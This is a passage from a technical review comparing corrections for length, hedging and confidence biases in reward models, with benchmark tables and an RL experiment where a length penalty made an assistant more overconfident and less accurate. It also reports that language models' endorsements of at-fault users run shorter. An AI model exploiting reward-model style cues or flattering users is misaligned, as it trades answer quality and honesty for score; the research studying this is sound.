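Huang and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and subtract from each answer's score the average score of answers of similar length. Their full method estimates that average with local regression. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the scores of the answers closest in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and uses the line's value at that answer's length as the estimate. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The method needs no preference labels and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 scored answers.

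Across 33 reward models on *RewardBench*, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character lowered it only to 0.209. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that barely affects one model can make another favour short answers.

The correlation of 0.023 overstates the method's success because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same answers they used to fit the correction, and pooled answers to different prompts. *One Bias After Another* repeated the test on five reward models, with 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. Calibration lowered the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, meaning that the model favoured shorter answers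 after calibration.

The earlier example about Mauritania and vaccines suggests a reason. If prompts that need long answers also tend to get higher scores, a curve fitted to all prompts together exaggerates how much length affects scores within each prompt.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* applies its correction inside the reward model. Before the last layer produces a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this vector for correct maths solutions and for padded versions of them. They subtracted the average vector for the originals from the average for the padded versions and scaled the difference to a unit vector, p, which they used as the length direction.

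To score a new answer with vector h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h − (p · h) p

If the last layer is linear with weights w, removing the length direction p from its input h lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). If w · p is 0.5, the model rewards length, and a padded answer with p · h = 4 loses 2 points while a concise one with p · h = 1 loses 0.5. In a model that penalizes length, w · p is negative, and the same step raises the padded answer's score relative to the concise one. The same procedure can therefore correct both DeBERTa's preference for length and the newer models' overcorrection.

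On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built new directions from the longest and shortest answers to 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. Across the five models, the average strength of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

The five models include Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, so the results show whether the corrections help less as models grow. Each row below uses the correction for that row's bias. The hedging and confidence corrections work the same way, with directions built from hedged sentences and confidence labels.

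| | 0.6B before | 0.6B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to padding (points) | 11.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | 30.6 | −1.5 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.068 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.088 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.032 |

The benefit of explicit corrections doesn't generally shrink as reward models get larger. Removing the length direction eliminated about three quarters of the loss from padding and halved the within-prompt correlation at both sizes. The hedging correction helped the smaller model more, mainly because that model had a larger hedging bias to remove, while the confidence correction helped the larger model more.

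The corrections also had much larger effects than size on padding and hedging. Greater size reduced the loss from hedging by 7.5 points, while the correction reduced it by 32 points in the smaller model and 21 in the larger. The length correction reduced the loss from padding by 9 to 11 points, while greater size did not reduce it. These comparisons use the same models and tests.

The hedging result probably overstates how well the correction works, because the researchers built the direction from the same sentence templates they used in the test. They also used RewardBench 2, which has ordinary answers, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10 for 257 cases where the correction changed the preferred answer. The average was 2.4 for the answers the reward models originally preferred and 3.3 for those they preferred after the correction. Accuracy on the full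 benchmark barely changed at either model size.

The two Qwen models did differ in how they represent length. After removing one direction, the researchers trained a new classifier to tell padded solutions from originals. The classifier still worked fairly well on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but was close to guessing on most of the others. The smaller model may spread information about length over several directions, which would make that information harder to remove completely.

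The evidence about size is less consistent for changes to the training data. For instance, pretraining on forum data narrowed the style-control gap far more at 7 billion parameters than at 72 billion.

### Editing neurons and reweighting pairs

Two methods from 2026 correct for several style cues at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* runs reward models on 500 *RewardBench* examples and records the activation of every neuron. It then identifies the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or word overlap with the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, the method replaces these neurons' activations with their median values. This changes fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, mostly in its early layers.

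The researchers used two small reward models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and FsfairX, to label preference data for training assistants. They report that these assistants did about as well as those trained with labels from INF-ORM, an uncorrected reward model with 70 billion parameters. For an assistant based on Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate was 37.5% with the uncorrected 2-billion-parameter model, 41.9% with the corrected one and 40.6% with INF-ORM. For one based on Gemma 2, the figures were 58.8%, 59.2% and 59.0%, so the uncorrected small model was already about as good as the large one. Matching INF-ORM is therefore weak evidence that the correction can substitute for size.

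*Patterning in Practice* describes a way to correct the bias by changing how much each training pair counts. The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They then sampled many slightly different settings of its parameters and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the losses on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. The negative of this covariance, which the researchers call the pair's susceptibility, estimates how the benchmark losses would change if the training pair counted for more.

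The researchers used the susceptibilities to calculate weights that should make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, then retrained it with those weights. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The new weights also sharply reduced accuracy on safety prompts that the assistant should answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and set separate targets for each subject. The second version raised accuracy on hard pairs by 10.2 points and lowered accuracy on easy pairs by only 5.6.

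The weights calculated at 9 billion parameters also reduced style bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The same training pairs evidently encourage the bias at all three sizes, and the 27-billion-parameter model was still biased enough for the correction to help. The weights transferred only partially to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Because the method aims directly at RM-Bench, some of its improvement there may come from fitting the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first set of targets and 4.3 with the second.

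### Corrections and size on RM-Bench

RM-Bench allows a direct comparison of several of these corrections with an increase in size. The style bonus below uses the same rough log-odds calculation as before, and the last two rows repeat the Skywork-Reward-V2 results.

| | Easy-hard gap | Normal accuracy | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length calibration, GRM-Gemma2-2B | 41.0 → 2.6 | 71.5% → 70.2% | 1.02 → 0.06 |
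| Length calibration, FsfairX (8B) | 38.6 → −20.4 | 75.7% → 74.1% | 1.02 → −0.50 |
| Neuron editing, GRM-Gemma2-2B | 41.0 → 38.6 | 71.5% → 71.9% | 1.02 → 0.96 |
| Neuron editing, FsfairX (8B) | 38.6 → 39.9 | 75.7% → 75.7% | 1.02 → 1.06 |
| Reweighting, first targets (9B) | 45.2 → 17.0 | 70.6% → 69.1% | 1.13 → 0.38 |
| Reweighting, second targets (9B) | 45.2 → 29.4 | 70.6% → 71.2% | 1.13 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3, from 0.6B to 8B | 35.5 → 21.8 | 78.0% → 85.7% | 1.02 → 0.79 |
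| Llama, from 1B to 8B | 33.5 → 10.5 | 79.9% → 95.0% | 1.02 → 0.81 |

Calibration and reweighting reduced the style bonus more than size did in either family, while neuron editing had almost no effect on it. But none of the corrections changed normal accuracy by more than about 1.6 points, while greater size raised it by 8 to 15 points. The corrections mostly raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy, whereas the larger models are also better at judging content.

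Calibration raised FsfairX's hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. The method overcorrected, giving the model a substantial bias towards plain answers, even though RM-Bench should suit calibration unusually well because length is only weakly related to correctness there.

The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, tested alongside the two smaller models, had a gap of 40.4 points without any correction. The uncorrected 2-billion-parameter model had almost the same gap, although its normal accuracy was 8 points lower. The models have different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that calibrating only the small model could make it look much less dependent on style than a model 35 times as large.

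Because papers may weight RM-Bench's subjects differently, the changes within each row of the table are safer to compare than the levels.

### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

A correction can remove useful information along with the bias, as Bu and colleagues found on prompts where annotators wanted longer answers. An average over all prompts can hide this loss if such prompts are a minority.

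*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a problem that accuracy tests can miss. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but an assistant trained on the corrected scores writes different answers, in which the remaining cues may matter more.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's score is quality + length + 0.5 × confidence, where each feature is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and quality is uncorrelated with the other two. Reinforcement learning raises the score but applies a penalty of strength 1 for drifting from the starting assistant. Each feature's average then shifts by its own weight, plus each other feature's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two features.

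Assistant A's longer answers contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, while in assistant B the two are unrelated. The correction sets the weight on length to zero.

| | Shift in length, before | Shift in confidence, before | Shift in length, after | Shift in confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | +0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Assistant B | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

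Without the correction, training pushes assistant A towards longer answers, and the extra hedging in those answers cancels the reward for confidence. With the correction, assistant A becomes more confident, although the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. The correction doesn't make assistant B more confident. A test on fixed answers would give the same result for both assistants, because the reward model and the correction are the same.

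The researchers also prove more generally that changing only the starting assistant can decide whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias to another cue or lowers quality, even when the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same. No score calculated from those fixed answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To tell them apart, developers have to optimize assistants against the reward model with and without the correction, then compare the assistants' answer quality and use of other cues. Comparisons of large and small reward models on RM-Bench also use fixed answers, so they don't show what an assistant would learn from each model.

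To test the idea, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant with reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and repeated each run with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

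Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right, although accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting assistant's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

The experiment is good evidence that penalizing length can have harmful side effects, but the shift to confidence explains only part of the result. Stated confidence rose by 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. Some of that loss may have come from the shorter answers, for instance if the assistant reasoned less before answering. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating the reward model's length bias, so a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

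Length can also be linked to agreement with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour such endorsements. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the assistant gave in to a user's wrong suggestion.

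The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections, including length calibration and the removal of activation directions. None had enough evidence to rule out that the reward model had shifted to another cue. For five of them, quality fell in at least one test. Twelve others improved the answers of optimized assistants, but their developers did not check a defined set of other cues. No study in the survey measured how confident those answers were.
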